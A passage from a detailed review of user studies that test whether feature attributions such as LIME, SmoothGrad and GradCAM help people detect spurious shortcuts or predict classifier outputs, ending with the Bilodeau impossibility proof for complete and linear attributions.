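The change is too large to be due to chance, but it's hard to say how much of it LIME caused. The students saw the same ten photographs twice, and being asked a second time how the classifier worked may have made them suspect that their first answer missed something. A control group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have measured this effect. Before they saw any explanation, 17 students already distrusted the classifier and 12 had worked out that it relied on snow, probably because both of its mistakes pointed to snow. The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier, so we don't know whether LIME would have lowered trust in that too.

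*LIMEtree* (2020) concludes that the importance of snow in the well-known husky photograph is in doubt. LIME can hide a segment of an image by filling it with the segment's average colour. For snow, this gives an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the model's output may barely change. Black patches can give a different explanation. However, the example model in *LIMEtree* also gives probabilities for chihuahuas and Eskimo dogs, so it is not the two-class classifier that the students judged. The 60 further photographs are good evidence that the two-class classifier did use snow.

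### Choosing between two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran larger experiments with crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The experiments used messages from two internet discussion groups, one on Christianity and one on atheism. Message headers and authors' names predict the group very well in these data but are useless elsewhere. One classifier was trained on the original messages and the other on messages with many of these words removed. On new messages from the same groups, the first classifier was right 94.0 per cent of the time and the second 88.6 per cent. On websites about the two subjects, the first was right 57.3 per cent of the time and the second 69.0 per cent, so choosing by the usual test accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the websites.

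The workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six messages with six words each, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. They were good at picking the better classifier in every version, and best when LIME supplied the explanations and an algorithm chose the messages. The algorithm starts from the size $W_{ij}$ of word $j$'s score in message $i$ and gives each word an overall importance

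$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

It then picks the six messages whose explanations together cover as much of this importance as possible. Selecting images this way could help the engineer who might otherwise never open an X-ray with a tag, but Ribeiro and colleagues had not worked out how to do it.

In another experiment, workers looked at explanations of the worse classifier and marked words to delete. Ten people each produced a cleaned classifier, five more people worked on each of those, and a third round brought the total to 250. After about 11 minutes of work per classifier, the classifiers generalised much better to the websites, which the workers had never seen.

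This is strong evidence that the deletions helped, because Ribeiro and colleagues measured the classifier's performance rather than people's opinions of it. But the workers knew they were looking for bad words. The study also had no comparison group marking words on a list made without explanations, such as the most common words in the messages, so the benefit of the scores themselves is uncertain. An author's name is also easy to recognise as irrelevant when it appears in a list of reasons for "atheism".

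### Captions on taxis and cucumbers

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) got a much worse result with images in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV. They printed a one-word caption at the bottom of photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, then trained four networks on them, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. Every taxi had the caption "cab" when there was no noise, and every caption was a random word at full noise. To find out what each network relied on, they checked whether its accuracy stayed high on photographs without captions.

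Fifty crowd workers then judged the network trained without noise or the one trained at full noise. In each task, a worker saw four photographs of one class with maps from either Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. The worker rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model, each on a ten-point scale, and gave a confidence rating.

Workers using the maps chose the right answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method's maps led to the right answer, the other's did not, so a worker who saw both would have had to know which to trust.

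These workers had advantages that the hospital engineer lacks. They were asked specifically about the suspected signal, and it was printed text, which is about as visible as a signal can be.

The correct answers are somewhat uncertain for the network trained without noise because, like the network trained on birds and dogs, it may be able to use either the picture or the caption. At full noise, the caption carries no information about the class, so the network has no reason to use it. Workers who saw the maps for taxis still perceived no difference in importance between the picture and the caption. In the tag experiments, sharp lettering received attribution even when models ignored it, which may explain this result.

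*Visual-TCAV* (2024) runs a similar test, apparently with a prompted AI model in place of the crowd workers. For cucumbers, the answers were right 52 per cent of the time with Integrated Gradients, 60 per cent with GradCAM and 97 per cent with the paper's own method, which adds a score for each concept to the map. A prompted model's answers may not match a person's, but the low figure for Integrated Gradients suggests that inattentive workers were not the only problem in the earlier study.

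### Rating a model for sale

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent reported some experience with machine learning. They saw dogs of four breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and attribution maps. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

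One of the models was normal. Another had learned from pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs, and participants saw it classify dogs on those same backgrounds. The other three conditions were a model trained on random labels, a model with a scrambled final layer, and a normal model applied to breeds it had never seen. These are the average ratings for the first two models, with medians in brackets:

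| Maps | Normal model | Spurious model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 (4) | 2.35 (2) |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 (4) | 1.98 (2) |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 (3) | 3.05 (3) |

The paper's abstract concludes that people fail to identify defective models with attributions and rely mainly on the predictions. This fits the other three faults, where wrong breed names revealed the problem, but it understates how much the maps helped with the spurious model. Gradient and SmoothGrad users rated that model 1.5 and 1.8 points below the normal one, and for each kind of map most participants explained their rating by saying that the map did not highlight what they had expected. The maps therefore raised doubts about the model, though Adebayo and colleagues stress that the ratings were spread out and that some people still recommended it.

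The Gradient and SmoothGrad maps probably lowered people's ratings of the spurious model. There was no group without maps, so odd pictures, such as a pug pasted onto a highway, might have made people suspicious on their own. But in that case the ratings with Integrated Gradients should have fallen too, and they were slightly higher for the spurious model than for the normal one. The choice of method therefore mattered a great deal.

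### The blinded study

Two years later, Adebayo and colleagues added a control group and tested whether a warning helps. They recruited 200 people, of whom about half had trained a model and 74 per cent had interacted with one. Thirty described themselves as machine-learning researchers, 21 as practitioners, and 52 as having no familiarity with the subject. The researchers randomly chose which of two groups to warn about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing.

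The task was again to judge a classifier of dog breeds. Participants rated on the same five-point scale how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, and explained why. They had SmoothGrad maps, TCAV's concept scores, a ranking of influential training examples, or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
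|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Control | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The asterisks mark the conditions that the paper reports as statistically significant. Its tests compare each condition's average rating with the control's, so two conditions with the same median can still differ.

Without a warning, people who saw any of the three explanations rated the spurious model 3, while the control group rated it 4. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nobody conclusively rejected the model. Only the warned TCAV users rated it as low as 2. The warned SmoothGrad users still rated it 3, which was not significantly different from the control.

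Whether this counts as failure depends on how the rating will be used. An explanation that moves people from 4 to 3 has given them some information, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so a hospital that received this rating would still have to decide what to do. A vague doubt may be enough if the tester will edit some images next, but if the rating is the last check before deployment, the model will probably go into use. The median also doesn't show how divided people were, because almost half of them could have chosen 1 or 2 and it would still be 3.

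Training examples lowered unwarned users' ratings of both the normal and the spurious model to 3, so the examples made people more cautious in general but did not help them tell the models apart. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered only the rating of the spurious model, so by this measure unwarned users of these two methods detected something.

The warning, however, lowered the median for TCAV by one point on both models. The gap between the models was one point with or without the warning, as it was for SmoothGrad. This weakens the case that prior knowledge made TCAV effective, since general suspicion would also lower a rating from 3 to 2. One-point differences should be read with caution, though, because in the control condition, people who got a warning but no explanation gave the spurious model a higher median than the normal one.

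A recommendation also combines two judgements, whether the model has a flaw and whether the flaw matters. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in pilot studies called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some people who gave the spurious dog classifier a 3 or a 4 may likewise have seen the problem and decided that correct predictions mattered more. Counting how many of them named the spurious signal in their written reasons, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow, would separate the two judgements.

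### Abstract animals and a strong baseline

Sixt and colleagues asked people which attributes a model used, rather than whether it should be deployed. They compared explanations with a simple alternative in which people looked at many images sorted by the model's output. They did not test attribution maps, but one of their methods highlights regions of images in a similar way.

Their images show two invented animals made of eight blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a Stretchy has them moved outwards. Some leg positions are equally likely for both animals. For those positions, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so that a network could classify them more accurately by using colour. They also correlated block shape with the animal, but only where the leg position already identified it. The background and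 the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

Because software generates the images, Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute at a time and record the effect on their network:

| Attribute | Predictions that flipped | Median change in output | Share of change explained by a linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
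| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Rotation | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |

They recruited 240 people with academic degrees and kept the answers of 192. Everyone watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and earned a bonus for each correct answer. One group saw the baseline, a grid of 50 images in five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Another saw concepts that an algorithm had found in the network, each drawn as highlighted regions on example images. The last group saw counterfactuals, altered images that raise or lower the output. The network $\varphi$ turns an image $x$ into a list of features, a linear classifier with weights $w$ reads them, and the network can also run backwards. Moving the features along $w$ and reversing the network therefore gives a new image:

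$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big)$$

The output changes by exactly $\alpha\, w^{T}w$, so the experimenter can choose the size of the step $\alpha$ to get a particular change. Participants then marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Group | All | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
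| Baseline | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals did not help people significantly more than the plain grid, although they did help them find the colour bias. People shown concepts scored well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The concepts correlated only weakly with the model's output, so the algorithm that produced them may be partly responsible. But participants also described a problem that any attribution map would have. When the whole animal is highlighted, the reason could be its colour, shape or rotation. Many people also expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently.

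Some participants in every group also mistakenly reasoned that if colour mattered, all Stretchies would have the same colour, and most of them missed the colour bias. People who thought in terms of "more likely" handled the exceptions better. This matters outside the laboratory, where shortcuts often hold only most of the time.

The scoring also has a weakness. Sixt and colleagues count background and posture as irrelevant because changing them did not move the output in a consistent direction. But rotating the animal moved the output more than changing the shape of its blocks, a feature they count as relevant. Someone who answered that posture mattered was wrong about what the model had learned from the data, but right that posture can change its output.

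### Recent studies of biased models

Two recent experiments also find a gap between the information people receive and how they judge a model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explain biased models. Some charts stated the output and the direction and size of each feature's effect, while others left readers to work these out. Stating them raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations, but it raised the perception of bias by only 0.22 and lowered trust by 0.26.

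*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tests whether extra material can win support for a bad model. Crowd workers judged a discriminatory model that predicts bar exam results. One group saw where the model came from, a candidate's profile and the decision, and another also saw accuracy statistics. As the title says, the extra material led to unjustified support. The study did not ask workers to find an unknown signal on an attribution map, so it is better evidence of how people act on explanations than of what maps reveal.

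### Why some studies succeed and others fail

The results differ partly because some spurious signals are easier to see than others. Snow and authors' names are easy to recognise once an explanation highlights them, but a colour bias is harder to recognise when the whole animal is highlighted. The captions, however, were just as visible as the snow. The caption study may have been harder because workers had to weigh two highlighted things against each other. LIME selects a few segments or words, and readers only have to judge whether they make sense.

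The studies vary just as much in the hints they give participants. The caption study told them which feature to suspect, and Sixt and colleagues listed the attributes to judge. The husky study named no feature, but the two mistakes among its ten photographs were a strong clue. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the husky example itself served as a hint, because participants read about the wolves and the snow before they marked suspicious concepts. Success with such hints is little evidence that an engineer would notice a model's reliance on a hospital tag without a reason to suspect it. Participants can still fail when given a hint, as they did in the caption study.

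How useful an explanation looks can also depend on what the control group sees. In the blinded study, the control group saw only predictions, which gave them little reason to doubt a model that was usually right, and SmoothGrad helped a little by comparison. The control group of Sixt and colleagues could compare 50 images with the model's certainty for each, and did about as well as people with counterfactuals. The husky study had only the students' first answers as a control. A control group given uninformative explanations would show whether people simply pay more attention when they have something extra to look at. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used such a control in a study where people predicted a model's outputs, and the uninformative explanations made them worse at the task.

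Expertise seems to matter less than expected, since crowd workers did well with words and badly with captions. Still, few participants resembled the engineer in the knee example. Even in the blinded study, only about a quarter were researchers or practitioners, and participants judged a dog classifier someone else had built, not a medical model they were responsible for. Evidence from medical experts is also limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight studies, 15.7 per cent of the total, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, SmoothGrad gave 35 neurosurgeons no significant benefit beyond the AI's prediction, but their task was to read brain scans, not to find a flaw in the model.

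None of these experiments let participants edit an image and rerun the model. A more realistic experiment would let all participants do this, show attribution maps to only half of them, and count how many edits each group needs to find the shortcut.

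## User studies of whether people can predict the model's output

Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. They test an explanation by measuring how much it improves those predictions. Finding a shortcut requires a person to judge which features ought to matter, but predicting an output does not, and anyone can check the prediction by running the model.

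### How a simulation test works

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two kinds of simulation test, both based on a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. Forward simulation asks for the output on a new input:

1. The participant studies 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's output.
2. She predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
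3. She studies the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. She predicts the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

The measure of the explanations is the gain in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions.

In counterfactual simulation, participants predict the model's output for an edited input. They are shown the original input, its correct label, the model's output for it and the edited version. They then repeat the task with an explanation of the model's output on the original. This comes closer to testing whether people can predict how the output changes when a feature changes, although Hase and Bansal's edits could replace several words at once.

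In both tests, the explanation must not give away the answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested showing people an input with its explanation and asking them to predict the output, but many explanations reveal it. LIME, for example, includes a predicted probability. SHAP is complete, so a person could add its scores to the average output on the baseline and get the answer without understanding anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore explained only the practice examples in the forward test and only the original inputs in the counterfactual test.

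People can also score well by ignoring the model and giving the correct label. In Hase and Bansal's study, a film-review classifier was 81 per cent accurate, so on randomly chosen reviews this strategy would predict its output 81 per cent of the time. Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by choosing inputs on which the model was right and wrong equally often. Likewise, half of the edits changed the model's output.

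### Text and tables

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses about two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

LIME was the only pure feature attribution among the five kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence nearly guarantees the output. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that flips the output. The prototype method uses a different network, which classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one. The composite method combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Its first two columns divide the responses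 by type of data, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Text | Table | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8* | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6* |
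| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results with asterisks are statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons, so either could be a false positive. The intervals are also so wide that most of these methods could have a useful effect that the study was too small to detect.

Participants in Hase and Bansal's study predicted the model's output first without explanations and then with them, so they may have improved through practice. Their attribution of any improvement to the explanations alone is therefore too strong. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. On the tabular data, accuracy rose with all five explanation methods, as it would with a small practice effect. But LIME's gain was about 8 points larger than the average of the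 other four, so practice probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated highly, so ratings are a poor substitute for testing people's predictions. A modest relationship remains possible, because their estimate of the change in accuracy on text when a rating rose from 4 to 5 ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 5.2.

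One review shows how an attribution can mislead even a careful reader. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" made the output negative. LIME's explanation had a starting value of 0.91 and listed five words, including all three that changed, each with a weight smaller than 0.04. Those weights suggest that no change to the five words would matter much. But LIME removes words from a text and measures how the output changes, so the weights did not measure the effect of adding "devoid". After seeing one of the five kinds of explanation, only 7 of 13 participants predicted the change.

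### Cats, horses, wolves and foxes

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) avoided the practice effect by giving each person only one condition. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could consult 12 similar training images with the network's answers. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for those 12 images, but not for the photograph they were judging. Separately, half of all participants saw the network's numerical scores.

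People with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for people without them. The difference is less than one more correct answer in 14 photographs, or about half a standard deviation, and is only just significant (p = 0.045). The numerical scores made no significant difference.

The mix of photographs makes these percentages hard to interpret. The network correctly detected the animal in six photographs, missed it in four, and falsely detected it in four where it was absent. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have been right 71 per cent of the time, more often than the people with maps. Someone who answered according to whether the animal was there would have been right 43 per cent of the time. Participants didn't know the mix, so they had no reason to always answer "yes", but the comparison shows how little they had learned about the network.

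Most of the participants' mistakes came from expecting the network to be right. Across all conditions, they predicted 79.4 per cent of its correct detections, 46.9 per cent of its false detections and 36.7 per cent of its misses. But the paper's conclusion gives 49.2 and 43.8 per cent for the two kinds of error. These figures are probably for the participants who had maps, because averaging them with the 79.4 per cent for correct detections gives almost exactly that group's overall score. If so, the maps mostly helped people predict the network's errors, which is what an auditor needs help with.

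The maps affected what participants noticed much more than how well they predicted the network's output. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84 per cent of the features listed with maps were ones a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55 per cent without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that this didn't lead to much better predictions because a map that highlights a horse's legs doesn't show how far the score would fall if the legs were hidden, or whether the tail could make up for them. Maps also can't highlight contrast or lighting, and may draw attention away from them.

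Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 crowd workers. Their three main comparisons used 723 of them, about 30 in each condition. In each of three rounds, a participant saw five images with the model's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. But one group saw no explanations at all, and another saw maps made without using the model, which highlight whatever stands out in an image.

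There were three tasks, each with two classes. The first used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues built. The second was to tell two plant families apart by their leaves, which few people can do. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large public collection, because a standard network often confuses these animals. For the huskies and the foxes, the model misclassified half of the images, so recognising the animal did not help people predict the model's output.

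Colin and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation after $K$ training images as a ratio:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{a person trained with explanations predicts the model})}{P(\text{a person trained without them predicts the model})}$$

The accuracies themselves are easier to read. These are averages over the three tests, in per cent, with asterisks for methods that were significantly better than no explanation:

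| Shown with the training images | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map that ignores the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4* | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9* | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| GradCAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |

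The husky result is the best evidence in these user studies that attributions can reveal a shortcut to people. The study had the control group that Ribeiro and colleagues lacked, and it measured what people learned about the model instead of whether they trusted it. GradCAM raised accuracy by 21 points, for a Utility of 1.34. People who judged only by the animal would have scored 50 per cent, so those with GradCAM must have learned something about how the background affected the answer. But the shortcut was easier to find because there were only two classes, one strong shortcut and many visible errors. The group without explanations also scored above 50 per cent.

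The results for the leaves show that attributions can help with a task people can't do themselves. For the foxes, none of the six methods helped, and five had lower averages than no explanation, but not significantly so. The best method also varied by task. GradCAM ranked first for the huskies and last for the foxes, and Gradient was the weakest for the huskies but among the best for the leaves. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly on two tasks.

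### Why maps helped with some images and not others

Colin and colleagues tested three explanations for the failure with the foxes. One was that the maps were unfaithful, meaning that they highlighted pixels the model didn't use. The researchers measured faithfulness with Deletion, an automatic test that removes the pixels a map scores highest and records how quickly the model's score falls. The maps for the foxes were no less faithful than the others. On the two tasks where attributions helped, some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were the least useful to people, and the overall relationship between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and possibly negative. A developer who chose a method by its Deletion score could therefore easily pick one that helps people less.

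They also considered whether the maps might be too complex. They measured complexity by the size of the compressed image file and found that simpler maps were more useful for the huskies. But the fox maps were no more complex than the rest, so complexity couldn't explain the difference between the tasks either.

Colin and colleagues' explanation is that a map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not what about those parts matters. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart, so highlighting the background is enough for a reader to predict the output. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the reader still doesn't know whether their shape, width or colour matters. To test this explanation, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look, using a standard score that approximates human judgement. The more similar the regions looked, the less useful the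 maps were, and similarity was high for every method on the fox images.

This fits the planted blur and the coloured block animals, where location also wasn't enough. But the correlation comes from six methods and only three tasks, and the tasks differ in other ways. The husky model followed a simple rule that a person could pick up from 15 images. The network that mixed up the foxes had learned a thousand classes, and its errors may not follow any rule that a person could learn from so few examples, however good the explanation. A test with similar-looking classes and a simple planted rule would help separate these possibilities.

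### Judging whether the model is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested people on a task related to simulation. The 320 participants saw a photograph with the network's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. They were shown the output, so they did not have to predict it, and a bird expert could do the task well without knowing anything about the network.

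Some people also saw an attribution map, either from GradCAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's score. Others saw a map of the most prominent object, made without the network, or the three most similar training images from the class the network had chosen. Everyone judged 30 images. Some of these were adversarial, meaning that tiny alterations had fooled the network. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

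| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map that ignores the network | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the training images than with GradCAM or the map that ignores the network. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with either the training images or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heatmaps mark only a rough area of the dog's body, and that the training images often show an almost identical breed, so either can lead a layperson to accept a wrong label.

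Maps appear more helpful when the results exclude adversarial images and are weighted to match how often easy and hard images occur in ImageNet. People with maps and confidence scores then reached up to 88.8 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent for people with the confidence score alone. But maps made without the network also helped, so the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the network.

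In a small follow-up, 11 machine learning researchers did the same task on ImageNet. The five given GradCAM maps were right 68.0 per cent of the time, and the six given training images were right 76.7 per cent of the time. Expertise in how these methods work didn't obviously make the maps more useful, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked some common automatic scores that reward a map for highlighting the region where a person has outlined the object. These scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.22 at most. This result is separate from the one about Deletion, because these scores measure agreement with a human outline, not faithfulness to the network.

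### When people can see the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a model that estimated New York apartment prices as a weighted sum. Some participants saw all of its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. For such a model, the weights are exactly what Gradient would return, and they determine every prediction, so an inaccurate explanation could not account for these participants failing to predict the model's output.

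In the first of four experiments, 1,250 crowd workers studied ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for others. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. All of them saw the same apartments and, on the ordinary ones, the same predictions. People who saw the two-feature model's weights made the smallest errors, roughly 0.9 standard deviations below those of the other three groups with a model. People who saw the eight-feature model's weights made the largest errors, about 0.6 standard deviations above the rest. They did worse than people who had seen only examples, even though they had everything they needed to calculate the answer. A second experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices gave nearly the same results.

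The researchers also included apartments on which the model was badly wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced this apartment because it counted each bathroom at full value. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though they could have worked out the error from the weights.

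This effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice the bathrooms. For an engineer reviewing X-rays, reading a map may similarly take time away from looking at the image, a drawback that simulation scores don't measure.

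### Language models as readers

Recent studies often replace the human participants with language models, which are cheaper and can take thousands of tests. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues examined whether this works. A language model read 20 texts with a classifier's outputs, then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 more. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts. Depending on the condition, the first 20 texts came with LIME's word scores, written reasons, concepts found in the classifier, or no explanations.

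Explanations slightly improved predictions for three of the four language models and worsened them for the fourth, probably because the language models were mostly solving the classification task themselves. When they received only a description of the task and the class names, they matched the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time on several datasets. The classifier was right 50 per cent of the time, so they must also have given the same wrong label on at least 40 per cent of its errors. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance.

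One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the reader has to learn what "Class 0" means. Poché and colleagues showed that this favors explanations that reveal the names. They made up an explanation that does nothing except attach the word "surgeon" to Class 0, and it beat every real concept method. They tested language models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

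*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) applied counterfactual simulation to attributions for a language model that answers questions about a text. A second language model had to predict the first model's answers to altered questions. Attributions that named the most influential sentence helped more than those that gave scores for individual words. Rewriting an explanation in fluent prose did not reliably make it more useful. According to Poché and colleagues, the model's own written reasoning helped considerably more than attributions did. Because a language model made the predictions, we can't assume that people would benefit in the same way.

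### The method and its reader

A simulation score depends on both the explanation and its reader. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model, not just any algorithm, must make the predictions. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation lacks the necessary information or that the reader failed to use it.

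The apartment weights were accurate and sufficient, so the poor predictions for the eight-feature model came from the readers or from the way the weights were displayed. With the edited film review, LIME's weights suggested the wrong answer, and reading them more carefully would not have helped. Either kind of failure could explain the fox results. Perhaps the maps contained nothing that could predict the network's errors, or perhaps the differences were too subtle for crowd workers to see after 15 examples. The second possibility is realistic, because Cardozo and colleagues' classifier found differences between heat maps in which they could see no obvious sign for a person to use.

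When people fail to predict a model's output, the explanations may lack the necessary information, or people may be unable to use it. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by training an algorithm on the same examples and explanations and comparing its predictions with people's. If the algorithm succeeds where people fail, a better display or some training might help them. If it also fails, that suggests the information is missing, although a weak algorithm or too few examples could produce the same result. A mathematical proof can rule out more than testing people or algorithms can, because it covers every possible reader.

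## A proof that complete and linear attributions can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues released the proof in December 2022 and published it in *PNAS* in 2024. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the model could be any member of a flexible enough class, no method of predicting from these scores how the output responds to a change in a feature is guaranteed to beat guessing, whether the method is a person's judgment, a rule of thumb or a neural network trained on attributions. Such a guarantee is demanding, though, because it would have to hold for every model in the class.

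### Reading an attribution as a test

Suppose an auditor has the attributions for one input $x$ and wants to know how the model's output would change if feature $j$ moved by up to $\delta$ in either direction while the other features stayed the same. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test, a procedure for deciding between two possibilities. In a loan model, the possibilities might be that the approval score rises with income near the applicant's current income, or that it falls. When the auditor is checking for a spurious signal, the possibilities are that the output responds to the feature or that it doesn't.

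Let $H_1$ be the set of all models in the class that show the behaviour she wants to detect, and $H_0$ the set of all models that show the alternative. She sees the attributions $\phi$ and reports the first behaviour with probability $h(\phi)$. If she follows a fixed rule, such as "report a rise whenever the score is positive", then $h$ is always 0 or 1. Values in between allow her to toss a coin when a score leaves her unsure. Her performance is judged by the worst case on each side:

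$$\mathrm{TPR} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \sup_{f \in H_0} h(\phi(f))$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is her chance of reporting the behaviour for the model in $H_1$ on which she does worst. The false positive rate (FPR) is her chance of wrongly reporting it for the model in $H_0$ on which she does worst. A perfect test has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0. If she ignores the attributions and reports the behaviour 30 per cent of the time, both rates are 0.3. Random guessing makes the two rates equal, so a useful test needs a TPR above its FPR.

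The theorem says that a complete and linear method never allows this:

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \mathrm{FPR}$$

The proof needs two assumptions. One is that the class of models $\mathcal{F}$ is flexible enough to contain sums of piecewise linear functions, which are continuous functions made of straight segments:

$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_p(x_p) \in \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for all piecewise linear } g_1, \dots, g_p$$

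Neural networks with enough ReLU units can represent such functions. Plain linear models can't, so the theorem doesn't contradict the earlier example of $3a + 2b$, where the attributions predicted every change exactly.

The other assumption is that the baseline must sometimes lie outside the region the auditor is asking about:

$$P_{X \sim \mu}\big(|X_j - x_j| > \delta\big) > 0$$

This usually holds for small changes. For example, if we want to predict the effect of a 1,000 dollar change in an applicant's income, and the baseline is a sample of other applicants, most of their incomes will differ from this applicant's by more than 1,000 dollars.

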